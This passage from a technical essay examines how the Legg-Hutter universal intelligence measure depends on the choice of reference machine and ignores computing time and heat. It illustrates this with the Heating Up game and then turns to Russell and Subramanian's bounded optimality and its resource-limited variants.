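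*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point", a machine that people would choose because they expect others to choose it. If that machine needs only short interpreters to run the special machines used in the proofs, the exact choice matters little for the paper's bounds, which tolerate small additive constants. But a difference of 3 bits may change a ranking by Υ, as the toy case shows.

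In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to derive the choice of reference machine mathematically. Let s be a string of a million random bits. On a natural machine, the probability that a random program prints s is about 2^(−1,000,000). On a machine that prints s whenever its program is "0" and otherwise behaves normally, the probability is more than 1/2. The odd machine can imitate the natural one after reading one extra bit, but the natural one needs a program containing all of s to imitate the odd one. Müller therefore proposed to measure how natural a machine is by how easily other machines can imitate it.

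Müller imagined a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit and becomes the machine that it imitates from then on. Stable long-run frequencies would be natural weights for the machines, but Müller proved that the walk does not settle into any. He constructed an infinite sequence of universal machines in which the ith reads i bits, returns to an ordinary machine if they are all 0, and otherwise moves on to the next. The chance of moving on is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third. The product of all these chances is about 0.29, so with at least that probability the walk never comes back.

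Some smaller sets of machines do have stable frequencies. In Müller's example, a particular string of input bits resets every machine in the set to the same universal machine, but somebody has to choose the string and the machine. Renaming the outputs of all machines in such a set gives another, equally good set. Since no encoding of the world in bits is privileged, Müller concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

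Averaging over all universal machines replaces the choice of one machine with a choice of weights. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies predictors that give weight to every universal machine and proves that any such average equals the prior of some single universal machine. Young's predictor can shift the weights as it sees more data, but Υ scores a policy from its first cycle, before there are any data.

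Weighting all environments equally does not help either. Hibbard considers finite environments that never return to an earlier state and gives equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Past percepts then carry no information about future ones, so every agent has the same score, the average of the possible rewards. He suggests writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, which would make them more like the physical world, and setting a minimum program length so that no single environment dominates. The choice of language would still affect the scores.

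### Symmetric machines and the Garden of Eden

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* proposes symmetry as one condition for a good reference machine. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and each environment has a twin in which every reward has the opposite sign. A machine is symmetric if it gives twins the same complexity. Any machine can be made symmetric by requiring each program to begin with a keyword, POS or NEG, that determines whether its rewards are reversed. On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores rewards loses in each twin what it gains in the original environment, so an agent that does nothing scores exactly 0.

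Symmetry determines that score but not how far it is from the maximum. An environment that always gives a reward of 0 is its own twin, so a symmetric machine can give it nearly all the weight. Every policy then scores close to 0, so "do nothing" is again within ε of the maximum.

Alexander and Pedersen's *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* uses a reference machine that is symmetric except for one environment, the Garden of Eden, which has a complexity of 1 bit while its twin has 2. In the Garden, the agent receives a reward of 1 at the start and loses it if it ever takes a forbidden action. For agents that ignore rewards, all other environments cancel, so Υ is a quarter of the agent's value in the Garden.

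One agent takes the forbidden action with probability 1% in each cycle, and another with probability 99%. Over infinitely many cycles, both take it with probability 1, so both score 0. Yet after ten cycles, the first agent still has its reward with a probability of about 90%, and the second with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Alexander and Pedersen give the two agents different scores by measuring intelligence in hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. They suspect that similar ties occur on more familiar machines but cannot give an example.

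As they acknowledge, discounting also removes the paradox. With a factor of 0.95, the expected total reward in the Garden is about 0.84 for the first agent and 0.05 for the second, before division by Γ. The paradox is therefore evidence against Legg and Hutter's undiscounted formula but not the discounted version.

### Comparing agents without the weights

In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) attributes dependence on the reference machine to the interpreter between AIXI and reality. He treats the agent as part of reality and replaces compression with "weakness", which indicates how many tasks a set of rules can be used to complete. Weakness is computable if finitely many programs describe reality. Bennett considers it objective because no interpreter remains, but the count still depends on which programs are available to describe the tasks.

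*Intelligence via ultrafilters*, by Samuel Alexander, compares agents in pairs instead of giving them numerical scores. Alexander's comparators treat each environment as a voter for whichever agent earns more reward there. A margin of 10,000 counts the same as one of 0.00001, and the comparison does not use Kolmogorov complexity. An ultrafilter is the mathematical rule that decides which sets of voters win. For any set of environments, either the set or its complement wins, but never both. Adding voters to a winning set never makes it lose, and the overlap of two winning sets also wins.

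An ultrafilter can let a single environment decide which of two agents is more intelligent, which is even more lopsided than Hibbard's machine. The alternative is a free ultrafilter, under which no finite set of environments can decide the comparison, so a few simple environments cannot dominate. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can write one down.

The ranking also depends on the choice of ultrafilter. Suppose an agent copies A when its first observation is an even number and copies B when it is odd. The ultrafilter treats as decisive either the environments that start with an even number or those that start with an odd number, so the combined agent ranks exactly level with A or with B. Alexander notes that a contrived reference machine could have nearly the same effect on Υ by making all the environments that start with an odd number very complex. He regards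 the ultrafilter as a catch-all for the judgements that any comparison of intelligence involves, such as how much risk an agent should take.

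## The Heating Up game: a task the measure cannot express

Changing the reference machine changes the environments' weights, but no choice of weights can make Υ depend on how long an agent takes to think. Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition.

### The case for leaving resources out

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from AI researchers, and several of these mention limits. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, described intelligence as behaviour that suits a system's ends and its environment "within some limits of speed and complexity". The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The AI researcher Pei Wang defined it as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Taken literally,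 Wang's definition implies that a system with all the time and memory it needs shows no intelligence, however well it performs. Newell and Simon require only that the behaviour stay within the limits.

Legg and Hutter consider such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent is subject to them anyway, so the definition need not mention them. They suggest this may apply to Newell and Simon's definition and to Kurzweil's. If the limits are not fundamental, the addition is wrong. If someone discovered a new and vastly more powerful kind of computing, Legg and Hutter think it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

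They add that we do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They call intelligence per unit of computing the efficiency of intelligence. They consider improving this efficiency a key goal of AI research, but they do not count efficiency as part of intelligence.

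Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to a test by W. D. Smith, who admitted only problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They reply that if a breakthrough let agents solve problems from a wider class, those agents would surely be more intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter respond that they do not care whether an agent is efficient or "absurdly inefficient", as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

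Υ does reflect one kind of speed, since an agent that needs fewer cycles to discover a good action collects more reward. Legg and Hutter call such an agent "data efficient". They also remark that solving a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually work.

But Υ penalises this kind of brute force only when the agent tries candidate solutions in the environment. Suppose a lock has 2⁴⁰ possible codes, and the agent has a formula for checking whether a code is right. If it enters one code per cycle, it needs about 550 billion cycles on average, by which time a discounted reward is worth almost nothing. If it checks the codes internally before its first action, it opens the lock in the first cycle and earns the full reward.

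### Why running time cannot affect Υ

Suppose two programs compute the same policy π and each runs in the same environment μ. Their first actions agree, so μ gives the same probabilities for the first percept. If both receive the same first percept, their histories are identical, so their second actions also agree, and the same argument applies to every later cycle. Each possible sequence of rewards therefore has the same probability for both programs, which makes V(π, μ) the same. This holds in every environment, so the weighted sum of the values is also the same, whatever the weights.

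Changing the reference machine or the discount therefore cannot distinguish the two programs. Replacing K with Levin's Kt, which accounts for how long the environment's program runs, cannot distinguish them either. Legg and Hutter suggest Kt partly because we would not usually call a very short algorithm simple if it took an enormous time to run, but they do not apply this reasoning to the agent. Alexander's comparison by ultrafilters also ranks the two programs equally, because they earn the same reward in every environment.

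Adding more elaborate environments does not help either. An environment could run a copy of the slower program, count its steps and withhold the reward if there were too many. But it would also withhold the reward from the faster program, because it receives only the programs' actions, which are identical.

*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Ramstedt and Pal, calls this kind of interaction turn-based. The environment pauses while the agent selects an action, and the agent pauses until the next observation arrives. Most reinforcement learning works this way, although *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) points out that the assumption is unrealistic.

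Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare an agent of this kind to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. They call such agents "dualistic" because the agent stands outside the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote, makes the same comparison for AIXI. It adds that a real artificial general intelligence would presumably need to know that its computations are subject to the laws of physics.

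### The game

Orseau and Ring (*Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, 2012) had complained that the theory behind AIXI and Υ ignores limits on computing resources. Soares went further with the Heating Up game, a simple task that Υ cannot represent.

An agent faces a box that holds ten prizes and is designed to give each agent only one. The agent can take its prize with a plain action, or it can crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, a function that is easy to compute but very hard to undo. The box also contains a thermometer. If the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys itself and the prizes, and the agent gets nothing whichever action it chooses.

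Suppose, for example, that the box displays the hash of a secret 40-bit code and opens fully for anyone who enters that code. There are 2⁴⁰ possible codes, or about 1.1 trillion, and the only way to find the right one from its hash is to try them. Testing one code takes one step, and the box destroys itself if the agent's computer takes more than a billion steps.

One program stores the right code and enters it immediately. Another tries the codes in order until one produces the displayed hash, then enters that code. The two programs act alike in every other situation, so they compute the same policy. A third program always takes the single prize but otherwise acts like the first two.

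| Program | Steps before acting | Prizes from a box without a thermometer | Prizes in the Heating Up game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the code | About 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Searches for the code | Up to 1.1 trillion | 10 | 0 |
| Takes the single prize | About 10 | 1 | 1 |

The search program gets nothing unless the right code is among the first billion, which has a probability of less than one in a thousand.

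A box without a thermometer is an ordinary environment, so Υ covers it. In that environment, the search program ties with the program that stores the code, and both beat the third program. In the Heating Up game, the search program comes last. No environment in Legg and Hutter's sense can represent this game, because it would have to assign both 10 and 0 as the value of the same policy.

Including the heat in the agent's observations would not let the measure express the task. A real robot with a thermometer could learn that heavy computation makes it hot, but in the formula the environment has to generate the thermometer reading from the history of actions and percepts. That history is the same for both programs, so their readings have the same probabilities, even though one program has taken ten billion times as many steps.

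One could also treat the heat as part of the action, so that the agent sends a temperature along with each choice. The environment could then destroy the prizes if the temperature was too high. But the program would choose which temperature to send, and the search program could send "cool" even after a trillion steps. To get the actual temperature, one has to run the program on a particular machine and measure the machine's heat.

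The best way to play also depends on the machine. A program that does not know the code can test just under a billion codes and take the single prize if none works. Its chance of finding the code is about 0.0009, so it wins 1.008 prizes on average. On a computer that gives off a thousandth as much heat per step, it can test nearly a trillion codes, and its average rises to about 9.2 prizes. Soares notes that whether a clever agent can crack the box without overheating depends on its hardware.

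AIXItl would not win even one prize, because the box would destroy itself long before AIXItl chose an action. AIXItl runs its whole contest in every cycle, however easy the decision, and each contest takes about 10³⁹ steps with the limits used earlier.

Nobody needs to have searched for the stored code, because the builder of the box could choose a code and then compute its hash in one step. But the stored code opens only one box. To open every box of this kind without searching, a program would need a table of all 2⁴⁰ codes, about 5.5 terabytes at five bytes per code. A search program of a few thousand bytes can open them all. If only program length is limited, as in the definition of Q*(n), the search program may qualify when the table is far too long. If only heat is limited, the table can win ten prizes, while the search program almost always wins none.

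### What computing does to the world

Computing causes delay as well as heat, and the delay is often more important because the world may change while an agent is thinking. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, measured the effect of delay with a small language model that reasons in text before each move in two arcade games, Frogger and Snake. They trained it on versions of the games that waited for its moves. They then tested it on versions that advanced each time it had produced a set number of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model generates one at a time), whether or not it had chosen a move.

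The researchers varied this number from 400 down to 50. Under high time pressure, the model lost at least 97% of its reward on every task. The researchers trained another version in games that kept moving while it reasoned. They showed it each new position as it reasoned and gradually raised the speed. It lost 18% of its reward on familiar tasks and 31% on unfamiliar ones. A third version, which moved without reasoning, was unaffected by the speed but earned little overall.

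Computing also uses energy, almost all of which ends up as heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

If testing each code means erasing 1,000 bits, Landauer's minimum for the full search in the Heating Up game is about 3 millionths of a joule of heat. A 100-watt processor that tests a billion codes per second would give off about 110,000 joules over 18 minutes, enough to warm a litre of water by 26°C. That is roughly 35 billion times the minimum, so the heat depends almost entirely on the hardware. The minimum also applies only to erasing bits. A computer that kept all its intermediate results, or reversed its calculations to clear them, could in principle give off less heat,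 but would need more memory or more time. Neither the policy nor the program alone therefore determines how much heat a computation gives off.

Memory uses physical resources too. The 5.5-terabyte table occupies storage that could have held other data, and someone has to build the table and fill it in.

Finally, a computation can leave traces that others can observe. Suppose a lock compares an eight-letter password with the correct one, letter by letter, and stops at the first mismatch. It sends back only "right" or "wrong", but a guess with the correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail. A burglar with a precise enough stopwatch can find the letters one by one, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 attempts. If the lock always checks all eight letters, the burglar learns nothing from the timing and may need up to 26⁸ attempts, or about 209 billion. Both versions of the lock compute the same policy,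 so Υ gives them the same score.

### A clock, a waiting action and a fee

One way to repair the measure is to add a clock to the environment. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, describe an environment that advances one frame at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent is ready. It applies the action the agent has submitted or, if there is none, a default action, usually doing nothing. The rules and rewards stay the same, but they explain that the agent becomes a "procedure" that runs in time rather than a function from situations to actions.

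Someone then has to decide how fast this procedure runs. Muppidi and colleagues use game-playing agents that choose better moves if they first simulate more possible continuations. They allow 32 simulations per frame, which corresponds to roughly nine frames per second on an Nvidia H100 chip. In Pac-Man, their agent plans for one to four frames at a time while a fast reflex policy keeps it moving. The drawback of planning is that the ghosts move in the meantime. On a faster chip, the same program could run more simulations per frame and would probably earn more reward.

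*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) measures time in tokens to make its tests independent of hardware, and Schneider and colleagues do the same. But this too means choosing a speed, because a token counts as the same amount of time whether it comes from a large network or a small one, although the large network needs far more computation to produce it.

Υ needs no change to cover a fixed delay. In Ramstedt and Pal's framework, the agent always has exactly one time step to compute its next action, and an ordinary environment can reproduce this by making every action take effect one step late. Such environments do not distinguish between the two programs in the Heating Up game, because the delay is the same for both.

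A clock also accounts only for delay. A very fast computer could finish the search before any deadline and still overheat, so the measure would have to account for temperature as well.

Another possible fix is to add a "still thinking" action. Schneider and colleagues use a similar null action, which their games apply whenever the agent is late. The formula for Υ would not have to change, because an environment could respond to the new action like any other. The box, for example, could destroy itself after receiving it ten times.

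Nothing forces the search program to send this action. It can complete the search within a single cycle while the environment waits, and then enter the code. The measure therefore needs a rule that the agent's machine sends "still thinking" after a certain number of steps. The value of the search then depends on the speed one assumes for the machine. With a billion steps per cycle, the search takes up to 1,100 cycles, and at a discount factor of 0.95, ten prizes that far in the future are worth about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ of a prize now. With a trillion steps per cycle, the program sends "still thinking" at most once, and its ten prizes are worth at least 9.5, nearly as much as if it had known the code from the start.

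A fee for each computing step would avoid the need for a clock. Muppidi and colleagues trace the underlying idea to Russell and Wefald, who in 1991 defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. In a box without a thermometer, a successful search earns nine more prizes than taking the single prize, but it may take 1.1 trillion steps. A search that long is worthwhile only if the fee per step is less than about 8 trillionths of a prize. Someone has to choose this exchange rate between steps and rewards, and also decide what counts as a step, because one machine may test a code in a single step while another needs a thousand.

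A uniform penalty per step also misrepresents the effect of computing in a particular environment. In the Heating Up game, the first billion steps are harmless, and the next one destroys everything. If each step subtracts a billionth of a prize, a program that takes 900 million steps loses 0.9 prizes for heat that would not have damaged the box. Muppidi and colleagues avoid such penalties for this reason. In their games, the drawback of thinking is what happens in the meantime, and the agent learns from the results when planning is worthwhile. Other proposals divide performance by the resources used instead of subtracting a penalty. For example, a comment on *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* quotes Ben Goertzel's "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", which normalises an agent's ability to achieve goals by the computing it uses.

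With any of these repairs, the measure scores a program running on a stated machine instead of a policy, as in Kosoy's *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*.

### Is cost a matter for engineering?

A defender of Υ can accept all this and reply that the measure concerns what an agent does, while the computation required is a problem for engineers. A commenter on the essay *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* makes a version of this defence. The essay objects to Legg and Hutter's informal definition because a billion dollars would greatly increase a person's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments without making the person more intelligent. The commenter replies that money is part of the state of the world and that an agent brings only its reasoning ability to every environment, so Υ is right to leave wealth out. The commenter describes Υ as a measure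 of learning algorithms, but concedes that the boundary between agent and environment becomes fuzzier when the agent is part of the world.

A fast computer is a resource, much like a billion dollars. Someone who buys a processor that is a thousand times faster has not learned to reason better, so the defence is persuasive for hardware. But two programs can take very different times on the same hardware. To sum the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion, one program may add them one at a time, while another multiplies a trillion by one more than a trillion and halves the result. The second needs only a few operations because it uses a better algorithm. The commenter considers the algorithm part of the agent, yet Υ gives both programs the same score.

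The rat example does not justify leaving out this difference. Legg and Hutter stipulate that the rat can solve problems as well as a human, and most readers will assume it does so about as quickly. If the rat needed ten years for each answer, far fewer people would call it as intelligent as a human. The example does show that brain size should not matter if the results are equally good and arrive equally fast.

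A measure that gives credit for results delivered in time is compatible with this. It would give the rat and the human the same score, and it would usually rank a vastly more powerful computer higher. The objection that resource limits are "wrong" therefore applies to definitions like Wang's, which require resources to be insufficient, and to treating intelligence per unit of computing as intelligence itself, which would rank the rat above the human. It does not apply to Newell and Simon, who require only suitable behaviour within some limits of speed.

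The objection that such limits are "superfluous" is correct for Legg and Hutter's informal definition. If two real computers face a real box with a thermometer, the one that searches for the code overheats and wins nothing. The definition need not mention heat or computing steps, because the lost prizes already count against that computer. The same is true of any test in which physical agents face real deadlines.

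The charge fails for the formula because Υ replaces real environments with mathematical functions that depend only on the agent's actions and past percepts, and these include no limit on computing unless someone adds one. A tester could run real programs and disqualify any that took more than a second to choose an action, and Υ would rank the rest without an extra term. But the tester would first have to choose a machine and a time limit, and a program that failed on one computer might pass on a faster one.

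## Bounded optimality: scoring programs on a fixed machine

Twelve years before Legg and Hutter published Υ, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard for programs on a given machine in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the machine can run does better at the given task.

They chose this standard after rejecting three others. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every moment, which would require it to compute instantly. A calculatively rational program eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started thinking, so a chess program can meet that standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A metalevel rational agent chooses the best computation for each decision as well as the best action, but choosing the computation also takes time and is often harder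 than the original decision. Bounded optimality avoids this regress because it applies to the whole program, including the time it spends deciding how long to think.

Russell argues in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a limited system, because nobody can say what to do when it is impossible to calculate what to do. He argues that one can only ask which program would do best on average across the decisions the system will face.

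### From a program to a policy

Russell and Subramanian treat a machine M as a fixed interpreter that works in time steps. In each step, M takes in the latest percept, executes a limited number of the program's instructions, updates its memory and sends an action. If the program has not yet produced an action, M sends a null action or repeats the previous one, and the program continues in the next step. The environment changes while the program runs, so its action may respond to a situation that no longer exists.

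A program l running on M produces a policy, written Agent(l, M), which specifies what M sends after every history, including null actions. The previous section's two programs for opening the box, one that stores the code and one that searches for it, no longer share a policy. On a machine that tests a billion codes per time step, the first sends the code immediately, while the second may send 1,100 null actions first, so they can earn different rewards.

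The value of a program is the value of the policy it produces:

V(l, M, E) = V(Agent(l, M), E),

where E is the environment. If there are several possible environments, V is the average over them, weighted by their probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest V among all the programs M can run.

Russell and Subramanian call a policy feasible on a machine M if some program running on M produces it in time. Many computable policies are not feasible on a given machine. For example, a personal computer could in principle find the best move in any chess position by searching every line of play, but it would run out of time long before it finished.

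A best program still exists, because the number of possible programs is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2²⁶ bits, or about 67 million, so it can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with some 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament rules. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), which applies the idea to human thinking, describes the standard as "attainable by its very definition".

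In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) prove that on some tasks every policy with a lower time limit does arbitrarily worse than the best policy with a higher one. For a situation described by n bits, for example, the lower limit might be n² steps and the higher one on the order of n³. Longer programs cannot make up the difference, because the theorem allows any fixed maximum on program length. The environment does not change while the policy computes, so the theorem concerns limits on computing rather than the effects of delay.

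### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has several procedures for reading postcodes, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each procedure has a running time and a quality, its probability of choosing the right bin. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the next letter arrives or the list ends, the machine follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

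The best program depends on what delay does to the reward:

- If the machine has to act by a known deadline, the best program is the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time.
- If each second has a fixed cost c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time.
- If the deadline is uncertain, a sequence of procedures can beat any single one.

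Suppose, for example, that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. One network takes 2 seconds and is right 40% of the time, and another takes 5 seconds and is right 80%. The fast network alone sorts 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of letters correctly, because it finishes in time for 80% of them. The slow one alone sorts 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% correctly. If the machine runs the fast network and then the slow one, it has only the first answer for half the letters and both answers for 30%, so it sorts 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% correctly.

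Finding the best sequence takes little computation. Russell and Subramanian show that some best sequence runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, which reduces the search to choosing which procedures to include. With 40 procedures, there are 2⁴⁰ choices, or about 1.1 trillion, but their algorithm avoids checking each one by building the best sequence from shorter ones. It takes on the order of n² × L operations for n procedures with a total running time of L. If the 40 procedures take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 time units, this is about 1.3 million operations. They also give faster algorithms for some common patterns of arrival.

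They simulated a sorter with 40 such networks, whose accuracy rose with running time. The best sequence and the best single network both gave their best overall results at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when arrival times became less predictable.

They also proved that the method tolerates imperfect information. If the machine has learned procedures within 0.02 of the best possible quality for their running times, and its estimates of their quality are off by at most 0.01, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the optimum. These proofs cover only programs that run a list of procedures in a fixed order. Another kind of program might sort more letters on the same chip, but Russell and Subramanian expect that the best program would be hard to find if far more kinds were allowed.

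### A faster processor reverses the order

Whether one program is better than another can depend on the speed of the machine. Two of the three procedures in Russell and Subramanian's running example show this. The quick one takes 5 seconds and is right 50% of the time, while the slow one takes 7 seconds and is right 70% of the time. The next letter again arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, so a procedure that takes t seconds finishes in time with probability 1 − t/10.

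| Speed of the machine | Quick procedure | Slow procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21 |
| 1.2 times as fast | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Twice as fast | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455 |
| Delay ignored | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The quick procedure is better on the original machine, but the slow one is better on a machine twice as fast. Under Υ, which ignores delay, the slow procedure always ranks first. That ranking is right for a fast enough machine but wrong for the original one.

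Lieder and Griffiths face the same issue when studying people. To derive the best mental strategy, they assume that a person's resources are fixed. They note that brain development or exhaustion can change those resources, and that a large enough change may require a new analysis.

### Ignoring constant factors

If a 20% faster processor can change which program is best, few general results about best programs will still hold when the hardware changes. Computer scientists faced a similar problem when comparing algorithms. They usually treat running times that differ only by a constant factor as equally good, so their results hold for many different computers.

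Russell and Subramanian carry this over to agents with a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor k, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. The version they use in their proofs requires this in the worst case at every level of environment complexity above some threshold, with the same k throughout. Another version gives the machine k times as much memory instead. They speed up the machine rather than allow the program more time because these programs control how long they run.

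In the mail-sorting example, the best score on the original machine is 0.25. The quick procedure already reaches it, and the slow one reaches it on a machine about 9% faster, so on average both meet the weaker standard. The third procedure in Russell and Subramanian's example takes 2 seconds and is right only 20% of the time, so it fails because it can never score more than 0.2, however fast the machine. Programs that meet the standard need only better hardware to match the best score, but the standard does not rank them.

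The criterion can also be too generous. In a single game such as chess, a program that searches every line would qualify if k could be 10⁵⁰. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program of this kind only if k were not enormous. When tasks can grow without limit, the same k must apply to all of them. Exhaustive search then fails if another program avoids the search, because exhaustive search wastes more and more time as the tasks grow.

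For ordinary computing problems, where a program receives an input and has to return a correct answer, the programs that meet the worst-case standard are exactly those that computer scientists already regard as optimal up to a constant factor. A single program can also meet the standard for many different kinds of time pressure. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. If the real deadline is 5 seconds, the program for 8 seconds is good enough, and all the programs up to and including that one take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. A machine four times as fast finishes them in 3.75 seconds, which is within the deadline. The same factor of four works for every deadline, provided that the program can tell when to stop, for example from a signal that the deadline has arrived.

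### Adding the universal mixture

Russell and Subramanian leave the choice of environments to the designer, so their standard can apply to a mail sorter or a chess computer. Υ uses one universal set of environments but does not account for computing time. Orseau and Ring combine the two approaches. They give every program t computing steps per interaction with the environment and l bits for its code and working memory together. If the program exceeds either limit, the machine sends a default output.

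A program may also rewrite itself. In each interaction it outputs an action and the program to use next time, which must stay within the same limits. It can store what it has seen in the new version and improve its own code. A program that needs more than t steps for a calculation can stop early, output a placeholder action and pass its unfinished work to the next version. The initial program's score is its expected discounted utility in a universal mixture like ξ, including the utility its later versions obtain.

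The limits rule out the short program that comes within 0.01 of AIXI with 100 stored bits. With realistic values of t and l, the program would never finish its calculation, and the machine would send default actions instead. The memory limit is also much stricter than the length limit in Q*(n), which allows a short program unlimited working memory.

When memory is limited, there can be a best program even if there is no best policy. In an earlier example, an agent that first presses "stop" in cycle k earns 1 − 1/k, so waiting one more cycle is always better. A program with l bits of memory has at most 2^l possible states. If it is deterministic and its percepts never change, it either presses "stop" within 2^l cycles or repeats itself forever without stopping. Among the programs that do stop, the one that waits longest is the best.

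Memory limits also affect how agents interact. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game is repeated for a known number of rounds, constant defection is the only equilibrium for players without such limits. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players have few enough internal states relative to the number of rounds.

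### A computable agent that is hard to find

Orseau and Ring note in a footnote that their definition is uncomputable, although the agent it defines is computable. The agent is computable because it is one of at most 2^l programs, all of which run within fixed limits. But the definition compares these programs by their value in the universal mixture, which is only lower semicomputable, and this makes the definition uncomputable.

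On at least one reference machine, no program can find the best agent for every t and l. Leike and Hutter describe such a machine, on which even a nearly optimal AIXI has to solve the halting problem. As t and l grow, larger tables of AIXI's actions fit within the limits, so the best agent comes as close to AIXI as desired. One can calculate from the discount how large the limits need to be. A program that always found the best agent would therefore solve the halting problem too.

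Orseau and Ring's agent stays within its limits, but nobody can say which program it is. AIXItl, by contrast, is an explicit program that exceeds the time limit on the programs it compares.

The search becomes finite if one replaces the mixture with a computable prior and counts only the first m cycles. One can then run every program of l bits against every possible sequence of percepts, add up its rewards weighted by the prior, and keep the program with the highest total. This finds the best program if the prior's values are exact fractions, or one as close to the best as desired if one can only approximate them.

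With l = 100, m = 90 and two possible percepts, there are 2¹⁰⁰ programs and 2⁹⁰ sequences of percepts, which make about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations. At a billion billion combinations per second, the search would take about 5 × 10³¹ years. With thousand-bit programs, it would take about 10²⁷¹ times as long.

This leaves out the time needed to calculate the prior. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) study priors that give little probability to data that take long to compute. They show how to compute one such prior in doubly exponential time (the exponent itself grows exponentially) and prove that polynomial time is not enough. Planning with such a prior takes additional time. For a version of AIXI that uses a speed prior, *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) derives a running time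 that grows exponentially with the planning horizon, even on a quantum computer.

Much simpler versions of the search can be hard too. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding a decision procedure that reaches a given average quality at no more than a given cost is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Specifying a classically rational agent is easier, since the same short program for exhaustive search works in every situation. They argue that the claim that evolution gave people efficient ways of thinking shifts the hard problem from the mind to evolution without explaining how evolution could solve it. Bounded optimality likewise leaves the hard problem to the agent's programmer. The mail sorter avoids this difficulty only because its programs have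 such a simple form.

### What the limits still leave out

The resource-bounded version of Υ depends on two machines. The reference machine determines the weights of the environments, and M determines how much computation each program completes in a cycle. Anyone who reports a score has to state both. We can infer little about a program's score on one computer from its score on another, and asymptotic bounded optimality only partly solves this problem, since it replaces the score with a yes-or-no classification.

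The score also still includes no penalty for computation within the limit. If t is 2 trillion steps, the program that searches for the code to the box finishes in its first cycle, as does the program that stores the code. The two again have the same policy and the same score, however much heat each gives off, so the Heating Up game still can't be expressed. Lowering t to a billion steps would make the search program late, but a program that searched for 1,000 cycles would still not overheat the box, because the environment receives only its null actions. The lower limit would also apply in every other environment, including those where heat does no harm.

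The environment also cannot alter or stop the program, as a virus or power cut could on a real machine. Only the program can change its code or memory. Orseau and Ring point out that such an agent is in effect immortal. The agent gets t steps per cycle whatever it does, whereas a real program might earn money and rent a faster computer.

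## Three measures that deal with time

Bounded optimality counts the time a program takes, but finding the program's score also requires running the environments, which under Υ can be far slower than the agent. As a result, nobody can measure Υ with limited computing resources, which is Kosoy's verifiability problem.

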